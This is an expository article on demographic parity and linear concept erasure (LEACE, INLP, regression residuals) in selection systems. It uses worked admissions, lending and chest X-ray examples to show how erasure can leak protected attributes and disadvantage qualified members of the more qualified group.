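| Share of all applicants admitted | Women (SD 1.0) | Men (SD 1.2) | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.1% | 77.9% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 17.9% | 22.1% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 0.53 |
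| 2% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.39 |

With 500 women and 500 men, a program with 200 places would admit about 89 women and 111 men. With the same scores but a higher cutoff, a scholarship for the top 20 applicants would go to about 6 women and 14 men. A lender that approves the top 80 percent would approve more women than men, because the men's scores vary more, which puts more men at the bottom as well as at the top.

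A test based on AUC would not detect this problem. Both distributions are symmetric around zero, so a random man outscores a random woman half the time, which means the AUC of the score as a predictor of gender is 50 percent.

Scores can vary more in one group because that group's documents predict the training labels better. When a scorer can't distinguish well between the applicants in a group, it gives them all scores near the average. Mean projection and LEACE don't correct for this because they match only the averages. Equal averages imply equal selection rates if the distribution of scores has the same shape and spread in both groups. Comparing the standard deviations of the scores is therefore a quick first check, though it gives little information about the extreme tail.

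Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, measured how close linear removal comes to parity in practice. They used tables of personal data, not document embeddings. In one task, a logistic regression predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the gap between its rates of positive predictions for women and men was 17.4 points. INLP reduced the gap to 4.2 points, and RLACE reduced it to 5.2. In the other task, predicting whether bank clients would subscribe to a deposit, the gap between clients under and over 25 fell from 6.7 points to about 1 with either method. Removal eliminated most of the gap in both tasks, but about a quarter of it remained on the income data. The results don't show how much of the remaining gap came from unequal spread and how much from errors in the estimated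 directions.

### Sorting applicants into several programs

Some institutions place each applicant in one of several programs or jobs instead of deciding yes or no. A typical classifier computes one linear score per option and picks the option with the highest score. After linear erasure, each score has the same average in every group, but picking the highest is another nonlinear step, so placement rates can still differ between groups.

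Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four clusters of points, which can stand for applicants to four programs. Suppose that after erasure each embedding has two numbers, x and y. Half the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the men are at (−1, 1) and half at (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0). The four programs use these scores:

| Program | Score | Who gets their highest score here |
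|---|---|---|
| A | x + y | Women at (1, 1) |
| B | −x + y | Men at (−1, 1) |
| C | −x − y | Women at (−1, −1) |
| D | x − y | Men at (1, −1) |

Programs A and C admit only women, and B and D only men, so each applicant's placement reveals their gender. Even a single program that used x + y with a cutoff of 1 would admit half the women and none of the men, which is the problem of unequal spread again. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if straight boundaries can divide the embeddings into regions that each contain only one group, a classifier with enough outcomes can recover the group almost perfectly.

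Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's choice of label can reveal gender after RLACE has removed it from BERT embeddings of online biographies. When they trained classifiers to reveal as much about gender as possible, four to eight labels were enough to recover nearly all of it. Because these classifiers were trained for that purpose, the experiment shows only that such leakage is possible, not that it is usual. Classifiers trained to tell pairs of professions apart revealed much less about gender than those trained to reveal it. An employer that sorts people into several jobs should still compare the groups' selection rates for each job.

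### Probes that cannot fail

The usual way to check an eraser is to train a probe model to predict the protected attribute from the erased embeddings. An AUC near 50 percent counts as success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading.

Their main dataset was CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. They embedded the photographs with four general-purpose image models and used LEACE to remove one attribute at a time. In each of 85 pairs of attributes, one was the prediction task and the other was the protected attribute. The table gives the AUC for predicting the protected attribute after removal, averaged over the pairs.

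| Probe | Tested on | AUC, range over the four image models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 50.0% |
| Linear | New people | 53.8–55.4% |
| Neural network | New people | 86.3–90.3% |

The first result had to be exactly 50 percent in every case because LEACE makes the group averages equal on its fitting data, so the best linear probe on the same data gives everyone the same score. A test on the fitting data can confirm that the software computed the projection correctly, but it provides no evidence about future applicants.

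The second result reflects errors in the estimated direction. After whitening, the squared distance between the group averages that remains on new data is roughly

(d − 1) / (n·p·(1 − p))

where d is the number of entries in the embedding, n the size of the fitting sample and p the share of people with the attribute. The strength of the original signal doesn't appear in the formula, provided that it was large compared with the error. A blatant gender difference therefore leaves no more behind than a moderate one, and doubling the sample halves the squared distance. He and colleagues fitted LEACE on roughly 93,000 images at a time, with 768 entries each. For an attribute that half the people have, this would allow a linear probe to reach an AUC of about 55 percent, in line with what they measured.

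An AUC of 55.4 percent can matter for selection. If scores are normal with the same spread in both groups, the group averages are 0.19 standard deviations apart. A scorer whose weights pointed exactly along the leftover direction would then put 22.7 percent of one group and 17.3 percent of the other in the top fifth. Most scorers would align with that direction only partly, so their gap in selection rates would be smaller.

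The neural network's result matters most to an institution with a nonlinear scorer, since such a scorer would have access to nearly everything LEACE was meant to remove. Whether it uses this information depends on the training labels. Detecting men makes a scorer more accurate if it was trained on past scores that favored men, but helps less if those scores were unbiased. A high AUC therefore doesn't prove that selection rates differ, just as an AUC of 50 percent doesn't prove that they are equal.

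### Leakage among people with the same diagnosis

A whole-pool test can also fail to detect what an embedding reveals about equally qualified people. He and colleagues examined this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung, and the protected attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. In a selection system, pneumothorax would correspond to being qualified, and the tube to belonging to a group with a higher qualification rate.

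After LEACE, embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gave. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack detected the tube with an AUC of 77.1 percent, where the diagnosis alone would give 50. An auditor who looked only at the results over all patients might miss this. The diagnosis and the tube are so closely linked that the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 88.6 percent over all patients, while the strongest attack on the embeddings reached only 80.4 percent.

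Part of this leakage is unavoidable when the groups differ in qualification rates. In the earlier example, 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men were qualified. Suppose a linear scorer gave qualified applicants an average score of 1 and unqualified applicants an average of 0, regardless of gender. Women would then average 0.4 and men 0.2, but linear erasure requires the two averages to be equal. They can be equal only if the scorer stops distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants, or if equally qualified women and men get different average scores. He and colleagues prove this for every linear score whenever the task and the protected attribute are associated. They also fitted LEACE on the same X-rays they then attacked, which rules out errors in the estimated direction. A linear attack on the RAD-DINO embeddings still detected the tube within each of the two diagnosis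 groups, with AUCs of 56.4 and 53.0 percent.

Regression residuals made the leakage worse. He and colleagues tested a version of this method that other researchers had proposed for chest X-ray embeddings. The table shows how well a neural network could detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Image model | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After regression residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
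| RAD-DINO | 87.7% | 77.1% | 94.4% |
| DINOv2 | 81.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 80.3% | 73.1% | 94.6% |

The two-number example from the previous section explains the increase. In that example, regression residuals introduced a gender difference by giving a woman and a man with identical documents different experience figures. In the X-rays, the average difference between images with and without a tube consists largely of signs of pneumothorax. Subtracting this difference from every image with a tube shifts those images relative to others with the same diagnosis, and a neural network can detect the shift.

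These results come from a single pair of attributes at one hospital, and only 34 images per test round showed a tube but no pneumothorax, but all three image models showed the same pattern. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, LEACE also left between 91.5 and 97.3 percent of the leakage within task groups, measured by how far AUC exceeded 50 percent.

### A checklist for selection rates

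Selection rates are easy to compute from a list of applicants with their recorded gender, and probes help explain why the rates differ. The following checks cover the failures described above.

1. Compute the rates on applicants who played no part in fitting the eraser or the scorer. In the admissions study, which rotated through tenths of the data, this would mean fitting a new eraser on each nine tenths.
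2. Use the scorer that will make the decisions, with its final weights, because refitting can change the gap.
3. Apply the actual cutoff, and look at both the difference and the ratio of the rates. The ratio also matters legally. If the number of places may change, repeat the calculation for the cutoffs that could result.
4. Allow for chance. In a pool of 1,112 applicants, half of them women, with a fifth admitted, the gap between the rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points even if the true rates are equal. A real gap like the one between 17.9 and 22.1 percent could easily pass for noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 6,400 applicants, which for most programs means combining several years.
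5. Repeat the comparison for each program or job, and among applicants with similar past scores. Equal rates in the whole pool can conceal unequal treatment of similar applicants, although comparisons based on past scores are only as trustworthy as the people who assigned them.

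## Which qualified applicants lose, and how many

Neither group loses places under equal selection rates if women and men are equally qualified. If a larger share of one group is qualified, some of its qualified applicants lose their places to applicants from the other group. The number who lose out depends on how many places there are and how much the groups differ in qualifications.

In a hypothetical pool, 300 of 500 women (60 percent) and 200 of 500 men (40 percent) are qualified. We assume for now that these are the true rates, not rates taken from an officer's possibly biased records.

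### Equal rates with perfect information

Suppose the selector knows exactly who is qualified and has 500 places. Without any constraint, it admits the 500 qualified applicants. Demographic parity allows only 250 women, so the selector rejects 50 qualified women. The other 250 places go to men, but only 200 men are qualified, so it admits 50 unqualified men.

An eraser that makes embeddings fully independent of the protected attribute cannot do better than this, because it forces equal selection rates and preserves at most each applicant's rank within their own group. A real embedding preserves less, so a scorer that uses it will also rank some applicants wrongly within their group.

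With 200 places, the program can fill every place with a qualified applicant. It admits 100 women and 100 men, and an auditor who checked the qualifications of everyone admitted would find nothing wrong. But there are 300 qualified women and 200 qualified men, so a qualified woman has a 33 percent chance of admission and a qualified man has a 50 percent chance. A lottery among all 500 qualified applicants would give each of them a 40 percent chance, and women would get about 120 of the places.

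| Places | Qualified woman's chance | Qualified man's chance | Chance of either without parity | Unqualified men admitted under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 25% | 20% | 0 |
| 200 | 33% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 400 | 67% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 500 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

As long as everyone admitted is qualified, a group's true-positive rate is its selection rate divided by its qualification rate. Parity makes the selection rates equal, so a qualified woman has two thirds (40/60) of a qualified man's chance of admission, whether the program has 10 places or 400. Between 400 and 600 places, some unqualified men are admitted while some qualified women are rejected. At 600, every qualified applicant is admitted, and unqualified women are at a disadvantage instead. They make up 200 of the 500 unqualified applicants, but all 100 remaining places go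 to men.

The institution loses nothing when it has 200 places, because parity only moves 20 of them from qualified women to equally qualified men. With 500 places, parity also leaves it with 50 people who aren't qualified.

### When quality is a matter of degree

Most programs rank applicants instead of sorting them into qualified and unqualified. Suppose quality follows a normal curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.25 for women and −0.25 for men. If "qualified" means above zero, this gives almost exactly the same pool, with 299 qualified women and 201 qualified men.

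A selector who knows everyone's quality and has 200 places sets a single cutoff t so that

½[1 − Φ(t − 0.25)] + ½[1 − Φ(t + 0.25)] = 0.20

The solution is t = 0.87, which admits about 134 women and 66 men. Parity admits the top fifth of each group, so the cutoff is 1.09 for women and 0.59 for men. Ranking everyone together would give the same result after subtracting 0.25 from every woman's quality and adding 0.25 to every man's. Mean projection made the same kind of adjustment to experience in the two-number example.

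The change causes 34 women with quality between 0.87 and 1.09 to lose their places to 34 men with quality between 0.59 and 0.87. These 34 are a quarter of the women who would have earned a place. They average 0.98 and the men 0.72, so each exchange lowers quality by about 0.25. Across all 200 places, the average quality of those selected falls from 1.44 to 1.40. The program would probably never notice this drop, because chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.05 from year to year.

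| Places | Women admitted by quality alone | Women admitted under parity | Share of those women who lose their place | Average quality, by quality alone | Average quality under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 299 | 250 | 16% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 134 | 100 | 25% | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 37 | 25 | 33% | 2.13 | 2.06 |

A larger share of women lose places as programs become more selective, because a small difference in averages produces a large difference in numbers at the top of the distribution. The average loss stays small because equalizing selection rates swaps only applicants close to the cutoff, who differ little from one another.

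As the gap between the group averages widens, the loss in average quality grows faster than the number of people displaced. Doubling the gap, to averages of +0.5 and −0.5, raises the number of women who lose their places from 34 to 63 and the loss in average quality from 0.04 to 0.17. A wider gap means more exchanges and a greater loss in each, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the gap.

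Ranking by quality alone does not satisfy equal opportunity either. Of the applicants above zero, it admits 45 percent of the women and 33 percent of the men, since the qualified women in this pool are also better on average than the qualified men. Parity admits 33 percent of these women and 50 percent of these men. Equal opportunity would fall between the two, admitting about 120 women and 80 men. Parity therefore unfairly denies places to 34 women if the standard is a strict ranking, and to about 20 if it is equal opportunity.

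### The fewest errors that parity allows

The 500-place case is an example of a general limit. A group's error rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified but rejected, or unqualified but admitted. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their qualification rates, for every embedding and every scorer.

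The proof has two steps. It uses q for a group's qualification rate, s for its selection rate and e for its error rate, with subscripts w and m for women and men.

1. In either group, the number selected equals the number qualified, minus the qualified applicants rejected, plus the unqualified applicants admitted. The selection rate can therefore differ from the qualification rate by no more than the error rate: |q − s| ≤ e.
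2. Under parity, s is the same for both groups, so q_w − q_m = (q_w − s) + (s − q_m) ≤ e_w + e_m.

In the pool of 1,000, the gap between women's and men's qualification rates is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. With 500 places and perfect information, the selector makes the wrong decision on 50 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men, or 10 percent of each group. These error rates add up to exactly the 20-point gap, so no method could make fewer mistakes and keep selection rates equal. The total is the same for any number of places from 400 to 600, but the split between the groups changes. With 400 places, all the errors are rejections of qualified women, and with 600 they are all admissions of unqualified men.

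Under parity, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap in qualification rates, here 10 percent. This bound doesn't depend on group size, so the error rate can be low for the whole pool but high for a minority. Suppose 50 women and 950 men apply for 400 places, and 30 of the women and 380 of the men are qualified. Parity gives 20 places to women and 380 to men, all of whom are qualified. Only 10 of the 1,000 applicants are wrongly rejected, but they are a third of the qualified women. Without parity, 10 qualified applicants would still be rejected, but a lottery among all the qualified applicants would reject fewer than one woman on average.

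With 200 places in the original pool, the bound does not help identify the harm. The program must reject 300 qualified applicants whatever it does, and with equal group sizes the error rates add up to 60 points with or without parity. Parity changes only which 300 qualified applicants are rejected.

Allowing some difference in selection rates reduces the minimum total error. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap in qualification rates minus the gap in selection rates. If the program with 500 places admits 275 women and 225 men, a 10-point gap in selection rates, it rejects 25 qualified women and admits 25 unqualified men. Each group's error rate is 5 percent, and the total of 10 points again equals the minimum.

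The minimum error depends on how well the embedding hides gender. In a balanced pool, if no model can identify gender from the embedding with more than 55 percent accuracy, men's and women's selection rates can differ by at most 10 points, so the two error rates here must add up to at least 10 points. Hiding gender completely raises that minimum to 20 points.

Zhao and Gordon tested the theory on data from the 1994 US census, using a neural network to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned that much. They trained the network against an adversary designed to detect gender, and varied the adversary's weight.

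| Weight of the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the two error rates | Minimum sum under the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 16.9 points |

Adding an adversary with a weight of 5 raised the lower bound on errors by nearly 16 points but the actual errors by only 2. The network was already making many mistakes, and presumably it came close to parity mainly by making different ones. The lower bound therefore poorly predicts how much accuracy an imperfect scorer will lose. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 barely narrowed the gap and added 6.5 points of error.

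*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect selector can have equal error rates across groups, or accuracy parity, even when qualification rates differ. But comparing error rates instead of selection rates would miss the harm in the 500-place case. Both groups have an error rate of 10 percent there, although the only errors are rejecting qualified women and admitting unqualified men.

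### The handicap that equal average scores create

Linear erasure guarantees equal average scores, which is less than parity but enough to put qualified women at a disadvantage. He and colleagues derive the size of that disadvantage from the averages alone. Suppose that a group's unqualified applicants have an average score of u, and its qualified applicants average d points more. If the qualification rate is q, the average for the whole group is u + q·d. After linear erasure the two groups' averages are equal:

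u_w + 0.6·d_w = u_m + 0.4·d_m

If qualification adds the same amount d to the average in both groups, this becomes

u_w − u_m = −0.2·d

Women then score 0.2d less on average than men, among both qualified and unqualified applicants. This handicap is the gap in qualification rates multiplied by d, so the handicap in points is larger when the scorer better distinguishes qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

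Even if d differs between the groups, a linear score that still distinguishes qualified applicants must differ on average between equally qualified women and men. This is the first part of Proposition 1 of He and colleagues.

The proposition does not determine who loses. If d differs between the groups, their overall averages can be equal in other ways. In each row of the following table, both groups have an overall average of 0.6.

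| Pattern | Unqualified men | Qualified men | Unqualified women | Qualified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same d in both groups | 0 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Unqualified applicants treated alike | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qualified applicants treated alike | 0 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

In the second row, qualified women bear the entire loss. In the last row they lose nothing on average, but only because the scorer separates qualified from unqualified women far better than it separates qualified from unqualified men. The erasure procedure isn't designed to produce that difference, so it is reasonable to start by assuming equal separation. An institution can check this assumption by computing the averages in its own data.

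Corollary 1 turns the handicap into the chance that one applicant outranks another. It assumes that scores are normally distributed among qualified women, unqualified women, qualified men and unqualified men, with the same standard deviation in all four. If d is 1.5 standard deviations, the first row of the table applies, and the handicap is 0.3 standard deviations. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the chances are:

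- qualified woman above unqualified man: Φ(1.2/√2) = 80 percent
- qualified man above unqualified woman: Φ(1.8/√2) = 90 percent
- qualified applicant above unqualified applicant of the same gender: Φ(1.5/√2) = 86 percent

Without the handicap, all three probabilities would be 86 percent. If β is the gap in qualification rates and Δ is d in standard deviations, the first two are Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) and Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2). As β approaches 1, the chance that a qualified woman outranks an unqualified man falls toward 50 percent. Under the same assumptions, a qualified woman outranks a qualified man only 42 percent of the time.

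For a program with 200 places and these normal scores, the table compares the results with and without the handicap.

| Admitted | Without the handicap | With the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women (of 300) | 110 | 95 |
| Unqualified women (of 200) | 7 | 5 |
| Qualified men (of 200) | 73 | 86 |
| Unqualified men (of 300) | 10 | 14 |

The number of women selected falls from 117 to 100, so in this example equal averages produce equal selection rates. Only two more of the 200 places go to unqualified people. But 15 qualified women lose their places, and the true-positive rate, previously 37 percent for both groups, falls to 32 percent for women and rises to 43 percent for men. As with perfect information, using an imperfect scorer leads to a small loss for the institution and a loss concentrated among qualified women.

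This handicap appears in real embeddings of the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) again stands for being qualified, and a chest tube for belonging to the more qualified group. When a linear scorer compared patients who had both a collapsed lung and a tube with patients who had neither, it ranked the first group higher 94.9 percent of the time before erasure and 61.4 percent after LEACE. For patients with a collapsed lung but no tube, compared with the same patients who had neither, the rate fell only from 88.6 to 80.8 percent.

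Comparisons between patients with and without tubes accounted for 73 percent of the scorer's total loss in AUC. The corollary, applied to the original embeddings alone, predicted a loss of 14.6 points of AUC from these comparisons, and the actual loss was 12.8. The prediction was too high because LEACE made the averages only approximately equal on new patients. On the celebrity photographs, the same kind of prediction explained 92 to 96 percent of the variation across 85 pairs of attributes. An institution with a linear scorer and a reliable record of who is qualified could therefore estimate the harm before erasing anything.

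LEACE restricts only linear scorers, so a neural network trained on the erased X-rays lost just 2.1 points of AUC. Making embeddings fully independent of the protected attribute forces every scorer to select groups at equal rates, which here rules out equalized odds unless selection ignores qualification altogether (Proposition 1, second part).

### The case against parity, and replies to it

Hardt and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, object that parity permits careless selection from one group and rules out a perfect predictor. The pool of 1,000 illustrates both objections.

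Hardt and colleagues note that careless selection can happen without ill will when there is little training data for one of the groups. Suppose that the scorer in the 200-place example identifies qualified men perfectly but chooses among women at random. The 100 women admitted then include about 60 who are qualified and 40 who are not. The selection rates are still equal, but a qualified woman's chance of admission drops from 33 to 20 percent, while a qualified man's stays at 50 percent.

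In this pool, the selector with 500 places predicted perfectly. It originally admitted every qualified applicant and nobody else, which is hard to call discriminatory, yet it had to make 100 deliberate mistakes to comply with parity.

Hardt and colleagues tested the argument on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, divided by race into four groups. They defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. In their hypothetical lending business, a loan to a defaulter cost the lender about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. With one cutoff for everyone, Black non-defaulters found it much harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters did. With separate cutoffs chosen to achieve parity, they found it easier than the others did. Parity kept 69.8 percent of the maximum profit, against 92.8 percent for equal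 opportunity and 99.3 percent for the single cutoff.

The lender's loss of 30 percent is much larger than the fall in average quality from 1.44 to 1.40 because each bad loan costs the lender a lot and the four groups' repayment rates differed considerably. An admissions office loses little when it takes one applicant near its cutoff instead of another it would have accepted just as gladly. The credit example also used each person's race to set the cutoffs, so it measures the loss from parity alone, without the additional loss from erasing information.

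Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines Dwork's and Hardt's objections and finds the case against parity rather weak. The risk of careless selection is not a reason to reject parity altogether, since an institution can combine equal rates with a check on whom it selects within each group. But in the pool of 1,000, a qualified woman has only two thirds of a qualified man's chance of being selected, even when the institution has perfect information and selects carefully.

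A defender of parity may also accept that qualifications differ and ask why. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed by the time they apply. Unequal schools or family incomes can lead two groups with the same potential to develop different abilities. If that explains the gap, one can regard parity as compensation that requires better-prepared applicants to lose places. But Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right exactly when group differences come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors, so showing that the gap has an unjust cause does not settle whether parity is right.

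Defending orthogonalization as compensation also makes sense only if the less qualified group in the pool is the one that suffered the injustice. Orthogonalization makes the same correction whatever caused the difference, so if women reached a qualification rate of 60 percent despite worse treatment, it takes places from the people it should compensate.

### The group that loses can be the group to protect

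Which group loses depends only on which has more qualified applicants in the pool. Institutions usually remove gender because they fear that past scores favored men, but Isley and colleagues point out that enforcing parity can penalize women if female applicants are more qualified on average. Women may still do better than they would under a scorer heavily biased against them, but they do worse than they would under an accurate one.

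*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical loan program to show how such a loss can go unnoticed.

| Income | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
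| All | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Men and women have equal overall approval rates, but at every income level the women's rate is 20 percentage points lower. A woman with a high income has the same chance of approval as a man with a medium one. If the program applied the men's rates to everyone, it would approve 70 percent of the women. The overall rates are equal only because the women's higher incomes exactly offset their worse treatment, so a lender that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that its program was fair.

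A group that is at a disadvantage elsewhere can have the higher qualification rate in a particular applicant pool. For example, if women expect an unfriendly reception from an employer, perhaps only the strongest of them apply. An eraser fitted to that pool would remove the resulting difference in qualifications because it is correlated with gender, and qualified women would lose out. Men might have the higher qualification rate among applicants for another job at the same employer, in which case an eraser fitted to that pool would work against qualified men.

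Even when the qualified applicants stay the same, their chances also depend on how many unqualified people apply, because parity gives each group places in proportion to its number of applicants. If 250 unqualified women join the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants for 200 places, and the institution refits its eraser, women make up 60 percent of the pool and receive 120 places. A qualified woman's chance of a place rises from 33 to 40 percent, and a qualified man's falls from 50 to 40. If 500 unqualified men join the original pool instead, men receive two thirds of the places, and the chances become 22 percent for a qualified woman and 67 percent for a qualified man.

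Some applicants in the more qualified group lose more than others. The usual erasers adjust each embedding according to what the applicant's documents reveal about the protected attribute, which is why the woman with neutral wording in the two-number example lost nothing. A man with the same experience whose documents read like a typical woman's would have been marked down as much as a typical woman was. The applicants most at risk are therefore well-qualified people near the cutoff whose documents resemble those of the more qualified group. A few of them may not belong to that group.

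Marginalization, a different correction, had a similar effect in the admissions data. Isley and colleagues scored a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application and averaged the two. Even when they trained the model on the officers' original scores, with no artificial advantage for men, it scored the female-presenting versions 0.67 points higher on average. The gap disappeared when they gave the model more information about academic performance and experience, so it apparently came from the model using gender as a proxy for strengths that the embeddings had missed, not from bias against men. Marginalization removed the gap anyway, which left fewer women among the top-ranked applicants.

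## Measured costs in accuracy and quality

Isley and colleagues did not run an orthogonalized model on their admissions data, so measurements of how removing protected attributes affects performance come from other tasks. In most of these, a model predicts something with a known answer, such as a person's profession or a diagnosis, and researchers compare its performance before and after removal. The results range from slight gains to a loss of 28 percentage points.

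### Recognizing professions from biographies

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used BERT to embed about 400,000 online biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. Its accuracy was 79.3 percent before LEACE removed gender from the embeddings and 77.3 percent afterward.

Erasure reduced the root-mean-square gap in true-positive rates between women and men across the 28 professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Before erasure, the classifier tended to favor whichever gender was more common in a profession. Erasure lowered the correlation between women's advantage in a profession and their share of its members from 0.867 to 0.392.

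The gains for female surgeons and male nurses are consistent with the handicap that equal average scores create. That handicap falls on qualified members of the group with the higher qualification rate, which among surgeons is men. Erasure helped female surgeons because the classifier had treated being a woman as evidence against being a surgeon.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and 5 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women are surgeons. Among both women and men, surgeons average 3 standard deviations higher than everyone else on a score for surgical content. A classifier trained for accuracy with access to gender will use a higher score threshold for women, because fewer of them are surgeons.

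| | Male surgeons recognized | Female surgeons recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses gender | 70% | 49% | 98.6% |
| After linear erasure | 61% | 66% | 98.5% |

Linear erasure handicaps male surgeons by (0.05 − 0.01) × 3 = 0.12 standard deviations, compared with the earlier disadvantage of 0.55 standard deviations for women. The handicap is smaller because it depends on the difference between the two qualification rates, four percentage points, rather than on their ratio, five to one. With 28 professions, most people are not surgeons, so the difference stays small even when the ratio is large.

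The result for biographies doesn't carry over to an applicant pool in which 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are qualified, because the ratio between those rates is modest but the difference is large. The biographies also involve no fixed number of places, so recognizing one more female surgeon doesn't prevent a male surgeon from being recognized.

In the real data, the correlation stayed positive, so the gap didn't reverse on average. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy by 0.8 points but undid nearly two thirds of the improvement in fairness.

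### A strong link between group and diagnosis

The chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied are close to the opposite case, since the rates of pneumothorax with and without a chest tube differ by 77 points. The researchers fitted LEACE and a new scorer on some patients, then tested on others. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, the results for detecting pneumothorax were:

| Scorer | AUC before | AUC after LEACE | Loss |
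|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.7% | 73.1% | 17.6 points |
| Neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 2.1 points |

Pairs with one patient from each group accounted for 73 percent of the linear scorer's loss. Nearly all of that loss came from comparing patients who have both pneumothorax and a tube with patients who have neither. These comparisons make up only about 39 percent of all pairs but account for 13 of the 17.6 points lost.

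After erasure, the neural network could still detect the diagnosis from more complex patterns, but it could also use them to detect the association with the tube. Its pneumothorax score ranked patients with a tube above patients without one 88.0 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as ranking by the true diagnosis would. For the linear scorer, that figure fell from 90.9 to 56.9 percent. An institution that uses a neural network probably hasn't achieved parity, so its small loss of accuracy doesn't show that parity has little effect on accuracy.

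Using a different linear eraser would not have helped the linear scorer. When He and colleagues tried SPLINCE, the results for refitted linear models differed from those with LEACE by at most 0.009.

### Forecasting the loss before erasing anything

An institution with a linear scorer can estimate most of this loss from the original embeddings. Applied to women and men, the method of He and colleagues works as follows.

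1. Fit the scorer to the original embeddings. On new applicants, measure its AUC for qualification among women only and among men only. Also measure how often a qualified woman outranks an unqualified man, and a qualified man an unqualified woman.
2. Convert the AUC within each group to a separation in standard deviations, D = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
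3. Compute how far equal averages will shift women's scores relative to men's. With qualification rates q, the shift is q_m·D_m − q_w·D_w.
4. Forecast the two cross-group rates after erasure: Φ((D_w + shift)/√2) for a qualified woman above an unqualified man, and Φ((D_m − shift)/√2) for a qualified man above an unqualified woman.
5. Subtract the forecasts from the rates measured in step 1, and weight each difference by its share of all pairs.

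In the pool of 500 women and 500 men, 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are qualified. If the AUC is 86 percent among women and 80 percent among men, the separations are 1.53 and 1.19, so the shift is 0.4 × 1.19 − 0.6 × 1.53 = −0.44.

| Comparison | Share of pairs | Measured before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified woman above unqualified man | 36% | 88% | 78% |
| Qualified man above unqualified woman | 16% | 77% | 88% |

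The forecast loss in overall AUC is about 2 points, because the gain in the second row offsets part of the loss in the first. Someone who looked only at overall AUC would miss the 10 points that qualified women lose against unqualified men.

He and colleagues tested the forecast on their 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs. The actual cross-group loss averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 points of AUC, depending on the image model, and the forecast was off by about 0.3 points on average. A regression that used only the gap in qualification rates was off by 1.4 points, so how well the scorer separates people within each group also matters. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, where the average gap was 23 points, the linear scorers lost 3.1 to 3.9 points of AUC, while the neural networks lost 0.1 to 0.3.

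The forecast assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, and it greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks. It also leaves out any loss within the groups, which was nearly 5 points on the X-rays. Most importantly for admissions, it requires a record of who is qualified. An institution that has only past scores can forecast how much less accurately it will reproduce them, but that is harmful only if the scores were right.

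### Small changes in other X-ray studies

The effects were much smaller in an earlier experiment. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues used regression residuals to remove age, sex and race from the embeddings. They trained a logistic regression for each diagnosis before and after removal, using two large American collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC and CheXpert. On MIMIC, the average AUC fell by 1.39 percent with embeddings from Google's chest X-ray model and by 0.14 percent with embeddings from two other models. On CheXpert, it rose by as much as 1.83 percent.

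Removal also narrowed some differences between patient groups. For one group, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs differed from the overall AUC by 12.54 percent before removal and 7.76 percent after.

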